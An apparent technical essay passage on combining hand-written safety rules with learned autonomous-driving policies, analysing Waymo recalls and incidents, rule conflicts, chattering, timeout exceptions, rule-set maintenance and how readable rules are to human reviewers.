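The violations continued after November. The school district of Austin, Texas, told Waymo in a letter dated 20 November that it had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. But by mid-January the district's count had reached 24. Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but judging whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than people would also require knowing how often they meet a school bus.

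When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

One of the later cases had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on a four-lane Austin street with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistance worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove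 past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Nobody was hit.

The new priority could not have prevented this. The car had stopped, and it left because a person gave it a wrong answer. With a safer interface, "Yes" would keep the car where it is, and "No" would release it only if the car's cameras also detected no flashing lights and no extended arm. The drawback is that a car that mistakes some other vehicle for a loading school bus would wait longer. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March.

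In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. The article also quotes Waymo as saying that the company has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

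Austin's published figures alone don't account for that majority. The district knew of 16 violations on 18 November and 24 in mid-January, so only about eight of the 24 could have happened after the fix was complete. NHTSA's count probably includes later incidents or incidents in other cities. The query is meant to establish what caused the incidents. Until it does, possible causes include the original conflict and wrong answers by remote workers.

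### Rapid switching between rule and policy

The Waymo cars stopped and then left too early. A car can also switch between two controllers many times in one approach. Suppose a car is approaching a traffic light at 20 m/s and the yellow-light rule outputs STOP, but the policy accelerates at 3 m/s² regardless of the light. The switching monitor described earlier tracks the stopping margin h, which is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop at 4 m/s². When h falls below a set value, the monitor passes control to a simple stopping controller, which brakes at 5 m/s² for extra safety. When h rises above that value again, the monitor returns control to the policy.

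At 20 m/s, accelerating for 0.1 s, as the policy commands, lowers h by 3.5 m, while braking for 0.1 s raises it by only 0.5 m. So the car brakes for 0.7 s, accelerates for 0.1 s, and repeats the cycle. On average it slows at 4 m/s² and stops in time, after about five seconds, but it accelerates about six times on the way. Real motors and brakes respond too slowly to follow these commands exactly, but passengers would still feel the car lurch, and the driver behind would see the brake lights flicker.

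Control engineers call this *chattering*, and projection can cause it too. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace it to filters that minimize only the correction at the next time step. Such a filter lets the system run up to the limit again and again. They built one that keeps corrections small across several future steps. On a small drone, it produced less than a quarter as much chattering as earlier filters of the same type and kept the safety guarantee.

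For the car, a wider margin is a simpler fix. If the monitor takes over when h falls to 2 m and gives control back only when h reaches 10 m, the car brakes for 2.2 s, down to 8.9 m/s, before the policy gets control. The policy accelerates for about half a second and uses up the margin, and the monitor takes over again. The car can't regain 10 m of margin before it stops, so it brakes to a standstill 4.7 m short of the line, after one burst of throttle instead of six.

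Commitment also removes that problem. If the monitor acts on the stored decision and keeps control until the light turns green, the policy cannot accelerate in the meantime. But the stopping controller may then have to steer too.

A third approach is to mix the two commands. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) suggests adding some of the safe command even when the safety controller isn't needed, because frequent switching between extremes is hard on motors and valves. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use the formula

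ã = (1 − λ)a_policy + λa_safe,

where the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the situation becomes more dangerous. The car then begins to slow before it reaches the limit, and there is no sudden handover.

Mixing the rule's commands with the policy's works for decisions of degree, such as how hard to brake for a car ahead. It can fail when the choice is between stopping and going, because an equal mix of the two is the half-braking that took the car through a red light in the earlier example. Engineers who want smooth control at a yellow light should therefore choose between stopping and going first, and mix commands only to carry out that choice.

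### The policy after an override

Once an override ends, the policy has to continue from wherever the rule left the car. In the earlier switching example, the car stops 4 m short of the line and waits for the light to turn green. A policy that used to drive through such lights will rarely have been in that position, so it may not start the car moving again.

Imitation learning makes the car more likely to stay stopped at a green light after the rule has released it. Suppose a recorded driver waits 30 s at a light and the recording has ten frames a second. The driver stays put in about 300 frames and moves off in one. A policy that has learned "if the car is standing still, keep standing still" is right in nearly all of them. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) calls this the *inertia problem*. A rule that makes the car stop more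 often gives this problem more chances to occur.

The same thing happens to robots. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A safety filter based on control barrier functions pushed the arm away from obstacles. This left the arm beside its usual path, where the policy had hardly any training, and the arm often failed to finish the task.

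Huang and colleagues addressed this by changing the demonstrations while keeping the same filter. People usually demonstrate a task the same way each time. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations fixed but had some follow curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle present. In a second version, they put obstacles in the way and recorded several routes around them. In the best case, the arm finished the task without a collision in 90% of runs, compared with 0% for policies trained on the usual demonstrations.

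They also give a short mathematical argument. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the usual recordings, p_ν that in the varied ones, and p_S the distribution of states that the filtered robot actually visits. If a fraction β of the recordings is varied, the mixture p′ satisfies

TV(p′, p_S) ≤ (1 − β)TV(p₀, p_S) + βTV(p_ν, p_S),

where TV measures the difference between two distributions, from 0 for identical ones to 2 for ones with no overlap. If the usual recordings are at a distance of 1.6 and the varied ones at 1.0, an even mixture is at most 1.3 away. So varied recordings help whenever they lie closer to p_S than the usual ones do. But nobody knows p_S before the robot runs, and it can shift once the policy has been trained on new data. Huang and colleagues treat it as fixed. The inequality also concerns only which states the training data cover, and a policy can still fail in a state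 that it has seen. The experiments are the better evidence.

A car that only brakes poses less of a problem than the arm because it stays on the path the policy chose. Only its speed and position along that path become unfamiliar to the policy. The matching remedy would be to record drivers slowing at various rates and moving off from various distances behind the line.

Splitting control between a rule and a policy can cause problems even during the override. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose walking policy had trained with the arms held still. When something other than the policy held one arm out to the side, the robot's tilt quadrupled within two seconds and it fell, because the extra sideways load acted on the hip joint that walking already strained the most. Control of a car is split in the same way when a rule operates the pedals and leaves the steering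 to a policy that trained with both. The policy may steer in a way that suits a gentle approach to a bend but not hard braking in it.

The fix for the robot was to move its arms during training, both in fixed sequences and at random, and to let the policy observe their positions and speeds. The policy did not receive the commands that moved the arms, so it didn't matter later whether a script or a person controlled them. Engineers could train a steering policy the same way, by braking the simulated car at random moments and giving the policy the car's speed.

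### Two rules that demand opposite things

Each added rule can also conflict with existing rules. Suppose the car detects the yellow light late, when it is 60 m from the line at 20 m/s with 2.5 s of yellow left, and a van is following closely. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, the car has to brake at 3.7 m/s² to stop at the line. A second rule limits braking to 2.5 m/s² when a vehicle is close behind, so no command obeys both rules.

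| Action | Crosses the line | Braking above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 3.7 m/s² | no | 1.2 m/s² |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 1.2 s after red | none |
| Hold speed | 0.5 s after red | none |

If the code only reports that no command is permitted, something else has to choose one. If it applies the rules in the order engineers added them, that order determines the command, though perhaps nobody intended it to.

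In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed ranking the rules explicitly. Each rule in a *rulebook* assigns every possible course of action a number that measures how badly that course breaks the rule. The engineers also state which rules outrank which. Course A is at least as good as course B if, for every rule on which A does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which A does better.

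If the red-light rule ranks above the braking rule, the car brakes at 3.7 m/s². If the braking rule ranks higher, the car holds its speed and enters half a second late. Neither ranking makes it brake at 2.5 m/s², the compromise that a policy trained on averages might produce, because holding speed is equally good for the van and breaks the red-light rule by less.

Strict ranking can also make the car brake too hard. With the red-light rule on top, running the light by a tenth of a second counts as worse than any amount of braking, so the car would brake as hard as it could in front of the van to avoid a trivial violation. A collision rule above both would prevent this, but only if the software can predict whether the van will stop in time, and that prediction usually comes from a learned component. Censi and colleagues also allow engineers to leave two rules unranked. When only those two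 conflict, the rulebook doesn't determine what the car should do, and the system needs another way to choose.

The car-parts company Aptiv, which had bought nuTonomy, describes a similar hierarchy under the name "structured AI". Its examples are a car that must stop at a green light for a pedestrian and one that must cross a solid line to pass a double-parked truck. Aptiv argues that developers can adapt such a hierarchy to different countries without rewriting or retraining the decision-making system, but gives no test results.

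Waymo's recall shows the benefit and the limit of ranking rules. Putting "stay stopped for the bus" above "don't block the bus" settles what the car should do when the two conflict. But on 12 January the car had a false answer about whether a school bus was loading, and ranking the rules could not correct that error.

### An exception that lets the car go

A rule that keeps the car stopped until the light turns green can keep it stopped too long. If glare makes the detector report red after the light has turned green, the car will stay stopped indefinitely, and its engineers will be tempted to add an exception to the rule.

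*InterFuserDVS* (Sakhai, Sithu and colleagues, 2026) extends the InterFuser autopilot with event cameras, which register changes in brightness very quickly, and with hand-written safety rules. The traffic-light rule applies when the network assigns red or yellow a probability above 0.7. If the car has been standing at a red light for more than 50 seconds, a "Forced Crossover" mode sends it through the junction to keep a false reading from stalling it forever.

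In CARLA, the car completed 100% of its routes, compared with 88% for the original InterFuser, and ran about one red light per 100 km. Sakhai and colleagues think the exception may have caused these violations, and call it a necessary trade-off in simulation. The infraction score (higher is better) fell from 0.84 to 0.77, while the driving score rose only from 76.2 to 77.2. These changes are what you would expect if the car finished more routes by breaking more rules. But the new version also has different sensors and other new rules, and Sakhai and colleagues report no run without the timeout, so we don't know how much of the change the timeout caused.

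The driving score encourages such an exception, because a car loses fewer points by running one red light than by getting stuck halfway.

The 50-second timeout would be dangerous on a real road, where red lights can easily last longer than that and a long wait is therefore poor evidence of a faulty detector. Suppose that out of 1,000 stops for a reported red, the detector is stuck in 5 and the light really stays red for more than 50 seconds in 100. The timeout would then send the car through 105 times, and the light would be red in 100 of those, or 95%.

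A better exception would depend on evidence of the fault it is meant to correct. If cars ahead in the same lane are moving off, the light is probably green, while cross traffic suggests that it is still red. A second detector or a remote worker could settle doubtful cases, although the school-bus incident shows that a remote worker can also be wrong. Like the 50-second timeout, Waymo's priority feature and its question to the remote worker both set a waiting car in motion again. Engineers may test how the car stops thoroughly and pay less attention to the code that ends the stop, even though an error in that code puts the car in front of crossing traffic or children.

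### Keeping rule and policy compatible

Conflicts like Waymo's begin with an update, so engineers can give each signal that a rule reads a *versioned interface*, a written description of what the signal means, how late it arrives and how often it is wrong. Its version number changes whenever any of these do, and the rule runs only with versions it has been tested with.

A signal's behavior can change while its format stays the same. Suppose a new light detector makes fewer false reports because it waits 0.4 s longer to confirm a yellow. The signal still reads "yellow", and by most measures the detector is better. But the yellow-light rule has not changed, so it still uses 3.5 s as the time remaining when it receives the signal, though only 3.1 s remain. A car traveling at 20 m/s that is then 66 m from the line is in the option zone by the rule's calculation. If the stored preference is GO,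 the car reaches the line after 3.3 s and enters on red.

Engineers therefore need to retest every rule whenever a learned component changes. They can start by running the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and comparing the predicates. For Waymo, such a comparison on recorded stops for school buses might have shown that the software was more often classifying the car as in the way. Recordings are enough for this step because it checks only the component's output, but engineers then need closed-loop tests to check how the car moves.

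Finding rare failures takes many tests. If a car fails in one of every 50 encounters with a school bus, engineers need 149 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. According to Ekbatani, Austin lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot in early December 2025, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. A district official counted two or three more violations afterward. A test of that size can find frequent faults, but a parking lot can't reproduce four lanes of traffic in which other drivers are passing the bus.

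Training the policy with the rule active gives it practice in the states that overrides produce, but can also make it dependent on the rule. Suppose the simulated car is close to a red light and the rule replaces whatever the policy proposes with braking at 4 m/s². Proposals to accelerate, coast or brake gently all lead to the same motion and the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. Cao and colleagues point out that the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. The finished policy may still accelerate toward every red light, in which case the car depends entirely on a rule meant to correct occasional errors.

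The mixing formula reduces this problem. With λ = 0.75, a change of 1 m/s² in the policy's proposal still changes the car's acceleration by 0.25 m/s², so better and worse proposals lead to different results during training. Cao and colleagues used the formula to train policies in simulation and on a real cart balancing a pole.

Engineers can also subtract reward for every override, as Aksjonov and Kyrki did with their emergency-braking rule. The policy can then learn unwanted ways to avoid triggering the rule. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a policy learned to land a simulated spacecraft while avoiding interventions triggered by the craft's vertical speed. When the trigger also covered speeds that the expert pilot used, the policy approached the landing area more slowly than the expert or its own earlier version. A car trained this way might slow down for every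 green light, because a slow car rarely needs correcting when the light turns yellow.

Before each release, engineers can measure how much the policy depends on the rule by switching the rule off in simulation and counting how often the policy runs a red light. If the count has risen since the last release, the policy depends on the rule more, and a missed detection has become more dangerous.

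## When does the rule itself give the wrong answer?

A rule can make the car do the wrong thing even if its code runs as written and it never conflicts with the policy or another rule. This happens when an input is false or the engineers didn't anticipate the situation. Programmers call such a rule *brittle*.

### Wrong inputs to the yellow-light rule

A car is 65 m from the stop line, travelling at 20 m/s, when the light turns yellow. Its rule uses a 3.5 s yellow, a 0.3 s delay and braking of 4 m/s². With these values the car is in the option zone, so both stopping and going should work.

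If the preference is GO but this light stays yellow for only 3.0 s, the car reaches the line after 3.25 s, a quarter of a second into the red. If the yellow lasts 3.5 s and the preference is STOP, but packed snow limits braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 86 m to stop and overruns the line by 21 m. It crosses the line at about 10 m/s, 0.7 s after the light turns red, and stops with most of its length still inside a 20 m intersection. GO would have been right on the snow, because the car would have reached the line before the red.

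The table shows where the car can really stop or go from when one of the rule's values is wrong.

| True conditions | Can stop from | Can go from |
|---|---|---|
| as the rule assumes | 56 m or more | 70 m or less |
| yellow lasts 3.0 s | 56 m or more | 60 m or less |
| delay is 0.5 s | 60 m or more | 70 m or less |
| speed is 21 m/s | 61.4 m or more | 73.5 m or less |
| braking is 2.5 m/s² | 86 m or more | 70 m or less |
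| braking is 2.5 m/s² and yellow lasts 3.0 s | 86 m or more | 60 m or less |

Braking deceleration has the largest effect, and its effect grows as the road gets worse, because the braking distance is v²/(2a). A drop from 4 to 3 m/s² adds 17 m to the braking distance, and a drop from 3 to 2 m/s² adds 33 m. In the last row, there is no right answer for the car at 65 m.

If the car detects the snow only by braking, it is too late to cross on yellow instead. If it brakes for half a second, detects the weak response and takes another 0.3 s to release the brakes, it is 43.8 m from the line at 18 m/s with 2.4 s of yellow left, enough to cover only 43.2 m. So the car needs an estimate of the road's grip before the light changes, perhaps from the temperature or from how much the wheels slipped earlier in the trip. The length of the yellow is easier to get right, because a fleet can time each signal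 as its cars pass and store the result in the map. The stored time stays correct until the city changes the signal.

### What a safety margin costs

Engineers can also give the rule pessimistic values. If it assumes every yellow lasts 3.0 s, the car at 65 m stops, even when the yellow lasts 3.5 s and it could have driven through. This affects cars that are between 60 and 70 m from the line when the yellow begins, a stretch that takes half a second to cover. If the signal has a 90 s cycle, a car that arrives at a random moment has a 1 in 180 chance of being there at that point. If a needless stop adds 40 s, the average delay is only about 0.2 s per approach.

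Stopping may be worse for the driver behind. To stop from 65 m away, the car brakes at 3.4 m/s². Suppose a van is following 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver, who expected the car to go through, takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The van stays about 8 m clear. If it is following only 10 m behind, it hits the car with a speed difference of 2 to 3 m/s. A last-moment stop at 6 m/s² is much worse. Even the van that started 20 m back then hits the car, moving about 10 m/s faster than the car.

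A margin on braking can even make the car run red lights. Suppose the engineers prepare for snow by setting both `a` and `a_hard` to 2.5 m/s² and keep the 3.0 s yellow. The rule now calculates that the car can stop only if it is at least 86 m from the line, and can go only if it is within 60 m. On a dry road, a car 80 m away could stop in 56 m, but it meets neither condition, so the code reaches its last branch, "too late to stop", and outputs GO. The car crosses the line after 4.0 s, which is half a second into the red even if the yellow lasts 3.5 s.

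Slowing down works better. With the same pessimistic values, the type I dilemma zone disappears at or below 2 × 2.5 × (3.0 − 0.3) = 13.5 m/s, so a car that approaches signals at that speed on snow has a safe choice wherever it is when the light changes. The trip takes longer because the car has to slow for green lights too.

### Laws and signals that the rule leaves out

Even with correct measurements, a rule can give the wrong answer if it was written for a different place. Michigan's yellow-light law is restrictive and requires drivers to stop if they can do so safely, while Washington's is permissive. A car in the option zone therefore has to stop in Michigan, where a rule written for Washington with the preference GO would break the law while working as designed. This is simple to fix because the car's map shows which state it is in. "Safely" is harder to put into code, since it may depend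 on the vehicle behind.

Human drivers are also an unreliable guide to these laws. In *Driver Understanding of Yellow Indication Laws*, Anderson, Jashami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 640 drivers in the two states and found that drivers in both commonly misunderstood the local law. A policy trained on recordings of such drivers may learn the resulting habits. A car that obeys the law may also surprise the driver behind it.

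The rule also fails at flashing signals. In the earlier pseudocode, a stored STOP lasts until the light is green. A flashing yellow means "proceed with caution", but if the car is 90 m away at the first flash, the rule treats the flash as the start of an ordinary yellow and outputs STOP. The car then waits at a light that will not turn green. A flashing red, which drivers treat as a stop sign, causes the same endless wait. The detector could identify a flash by waiting for the lamp to go out, but at 20 m/s the car travels 10 m in a half-second wait. Checking whether the light was green immediately before is quicker, because a steady yellow follows a green. That check fails if the signal is already yellow when the car comes round a bend and first detects it.

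A traffic signal without power shows no color, so the pseudocode has no value for the remaining yellow time. If a programmer had treated "not green" as "red", the car would wait until the power came back.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals, and its cars treat them as four-way stops, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. On 20 December 2025, a failure in the power company PG&E's network cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and tested that rule on a large scale.

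According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested a confirmation check before going. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the street and added to the congestion. As the outage went on, Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

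A little queueing theory shows why a check that works in a small outage can fail in a big one. Suppose one worker needs 30 s on average to answer, and both the requests and the answer times vary at random. If the worker is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before the worker gets to a request is

30 s × ρ/(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.1 the wait is about 3 s, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 4.5 minutes. If requests come in faster than the worker can answer them, the queue grows for as long as the outage lasts. More workers could answer more requests, but a company staffed for normal days can't easily add many within an hour. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem.

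Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stationary robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

Waymo responded by telling its cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively". This added a predicate, "there is an outage in this area", which should reduce the number of questions. But the predicate can also be wrong, for example where one neighborhood has its power back and the next does not.

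### Police officers and ambulances

An officer directing traffic takes precedence over the signal. If the light is red and the officer waves the car through, a rule against crossing the line on red keeps the car stopped. The learned policy may have proposed the right action, having learned from examples of human drivers obeying officers, and the rule replaces it with the wrong one. An ambulance stuck behind the car at a red light causes a similar problem, because the car may need to roll a few meters over the line to let it past.

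An exception for officers needs a new predicate that is hard to get right. Waymo recalled its fleet in November 2026 over intersections with manual traffic control. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

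A hand-written rule could easily fail in the same way. If its trigger condition is "an officer is signaling this car to stop", a passing truck that blocks the car's view of the officer makes the condition false, and the car goes back to following the light. The rule would need to store the officer's command, as the yellow-light rule stores its decision. It would also need a way to end the command when the officer walks off without waving the car on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan lists further complications, such as a person who isn't an officer waving the car through a red light, or an officer sending it toward a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive.

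### Keeping the car away from the problem

When engineers can't quickly correct a car's behavior in some situation, they can keep the car out of that situation. "Do not drive here in heavy rain" is also a hand-written rule, with a very broad trigger condition. Waymo used two such restrictions in 2026, one for floods and one for freeways.

The first began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive, but it did not change how a car responds to the water.

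This restriction needs only a forecast and a map, so it doesn't depend on the car detecting water, and Waymo could impose it within hours. But it stops many trips that would never have encountered a flood, and it gives no protection where water rises outside the forecast area.

The obvious narrower rule is "stop for water that may be too deep". A camera shows the surface of the water but not the bottom, so that rule could stop cars on a fast road for harmless puddles. Waymo has not said whether this problem delayed the repair. According to Traffic Technology Today, the company said it was working on additional software safeguards. NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo had listed as still in development. Waymo doesn't appear to have filed one.

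The restriction was still in use in November, and by then stopping had also caused trouble. Waymo had tracked the storm that flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one car still out stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the only passable lanes. A good rule for floods therefore has to specify where to stop and how to get out of the way. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo agreed to stop its San Francisco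 cars before the next storm, on 23 November.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone, or may have failed to recognize the zone.

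Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version recognizes construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

Waymo's corrective measures did not keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November because they kept entering construction zones despite the measures. The department also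 cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets. A new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, and for now its remedy is to keep them off freeways.

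The report on the first freeway recall lists 13 incidents over 38 days in April and May, and Rivers lists 11, none with injuries, over 40 days in the autumn. The similar counts don't show that the update failed to help, because Waymo's fleet had grown and its freeway mileage in the two periods isn't public. The autumn incidents do show that ranking construction zones above other hazards was only part of the repair needed. Workers can close a lane with a sign on a ramp, a row of cones or a moving police car, and the software has to recognize each of these before any ranking applies.

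### Patches on top of patches

Each of these repairs adds a condition, an exception or a new rule. A single addition is usually easy to understand, but hundreds are hard to maintain. Engineers learned this in the 1980s from *expert systems*, programs that used many if-then rules to reproduce a specialist's decisions.

XCON was one of the most successful rule-based systems. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changed rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite the system in it.

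Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible interactions between rules. Among n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might conflict. Five rules, the number in the guard tested on TransFuser v6, form 10 pairs. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and 6,200 form about 19 million. Each new rule can interact with every existing one, so the hundredth rule needs up to 99 pairwise checks. Conflicts can also involve three or more rules at once. If each of 20 rules can be active or inactive, there are 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million.

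In practice, most pairs of rules never apply at the same time. For example, a rule for school buses is unlikely to be active alongside a rule for freeway construction zones. If each of n rules can be active together with only k others, there are nk/2 pairs to check, so for a fixed k the total grows in proportion to the number of rules. With 20 rules that each overlap with three others, there are 30 pairs to check instead of 190. Narrow trigger conditions keep k small, while a broad rule such as "slow down whenever the scene is unusual" overlaps with nearly every other rule.

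Added rules also interact differently from the rules in XCON. In an expert system like XCON, one rule's conclusion is often another rule's input, so a change can spread through a long chain. Rules that only limit a car's commands don't feed into each other directly, but they still interact through the car's motion. If a rule for wet roads slows the car, the yellow-light rule receives a lower speed as input, and its output may change from GO to STOP.

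### Learned policies are brittle too

Handing these decisions back to the network wouldn't remove the brittleness. In the Fail2Drive tests, for example, a learned planner relied on traffic cones. To find that weakness, the testers had to think of removing the cones and then run the simulation.

Engineers can work out many of a rule's failures in advance. The stop-or-go calculation takes five numbers: distance, speed, yellow time, delay and braking. Each can be too high or too low, which gives ten cases, and engineers can use the two formulas to calculate how far off the car would be in each. An engineer can go through these cases in an afternoon, then have a computer try combinations of errors.

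That method finds errors only in inputs the rule already has. The pseudocode doesn't mention police officers, so engineers won't think of them by studying it. They learn about missing cases from their knowledge of traffic or from incidents like Waymo's. A learned policy can handle such cases better because its training may have included them without anyone listing them. Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but still slowing down and staying behind the police car. But Waymo's driver tried to pass, although much of it is learned.

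A rule can be worth adding even if it doesn't cover every case. Suppose that in 10,000 approaches to a red light, a policy wrongly drives through 100 times, and that in another 5 an officer waves the car through and the policy obeys. A rule that always holds the car on red prevents the 100 violations and causes 5 wrong stops. If the policy wrongly drove through only 3 times, the rule would cause more errors than it prevented. It might still be the better choice, since the officer can usually deal with a car that won't move, while a car that enters on red may hit someone.

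## What do inspection and audit gain from an explicit rule?

An explicit rule can make a system easier to inspect because a person can read it and software can check it against a specification. The car can also record each override with the rule that caused it, and engineers can review or undo a change to the rule on its own.

A system can have some of these advantages without the others. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes proofs about controllers that rest on *certificates*, which are additional neural networks. These proofs can cover a controller that nobody can read. DriveReg, presented in *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is readable but has no proof that its judgments are correct. It uses a language model to judge whether each possible maneuver is legal and safe, and the model cites the traffic rules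 it used, which anyone can check. In difficult written scenarios, 99% of its legality judgments and 94% of its safety judgments were correct.

### Can people use a readable rule?

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work out its output from its inputs in a reasonable time. The yellow-light rule is simulatable because anyone with a calculator can work through its comparisons.

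A learned policy can sometimes be written as an explicit rule too. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car and then had a computer search for a short program that imitated it. The program for the accelerator uses two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly on the center line, and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can see that no other sensor affects the accelerator.

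The programs were slower than the network, with laps of 62 s against 54 s on the easier track and 159 s against 110 s on the harder one. But they finished all four tracks they had not been trained on, while the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues call the programs human-readable by construction but did not test this with readers.

Tests with readers have given mixed results. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults whether every plan that obeyed a given set of rules would win a game of capture the flag played by simulated robots. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance. Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

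Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which are the ones an auditor needs to find. Experience with formal logic helped somewhat. Writing the rules in English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. The rules had only 17 to 49 symbols, fewer than the yellow-light pseudocode. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested that claim on people.

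A much larger study found that showing people how a model works can even make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. People were best at predicting the model's output when they saw a formula with two inputs. But those who saw the formula were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, and the difference almost disappeared when people were told on screen that the apartment was unusual.

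*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found that people with no training in logic could write and understand formal queries about how a simulated car behaved, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored parts of a query.

None of these studies had engineers review a driving rule, so they don't show how well such a review works. They do suggest that reviewers need worked cases as well as the code. The snow settings described earlier, for example, look cautious in the code. Their fault is much easier to see in a worked case where a car 80 m from the line could stop on a dry road but the rule outputs GO.

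### What a proof covers

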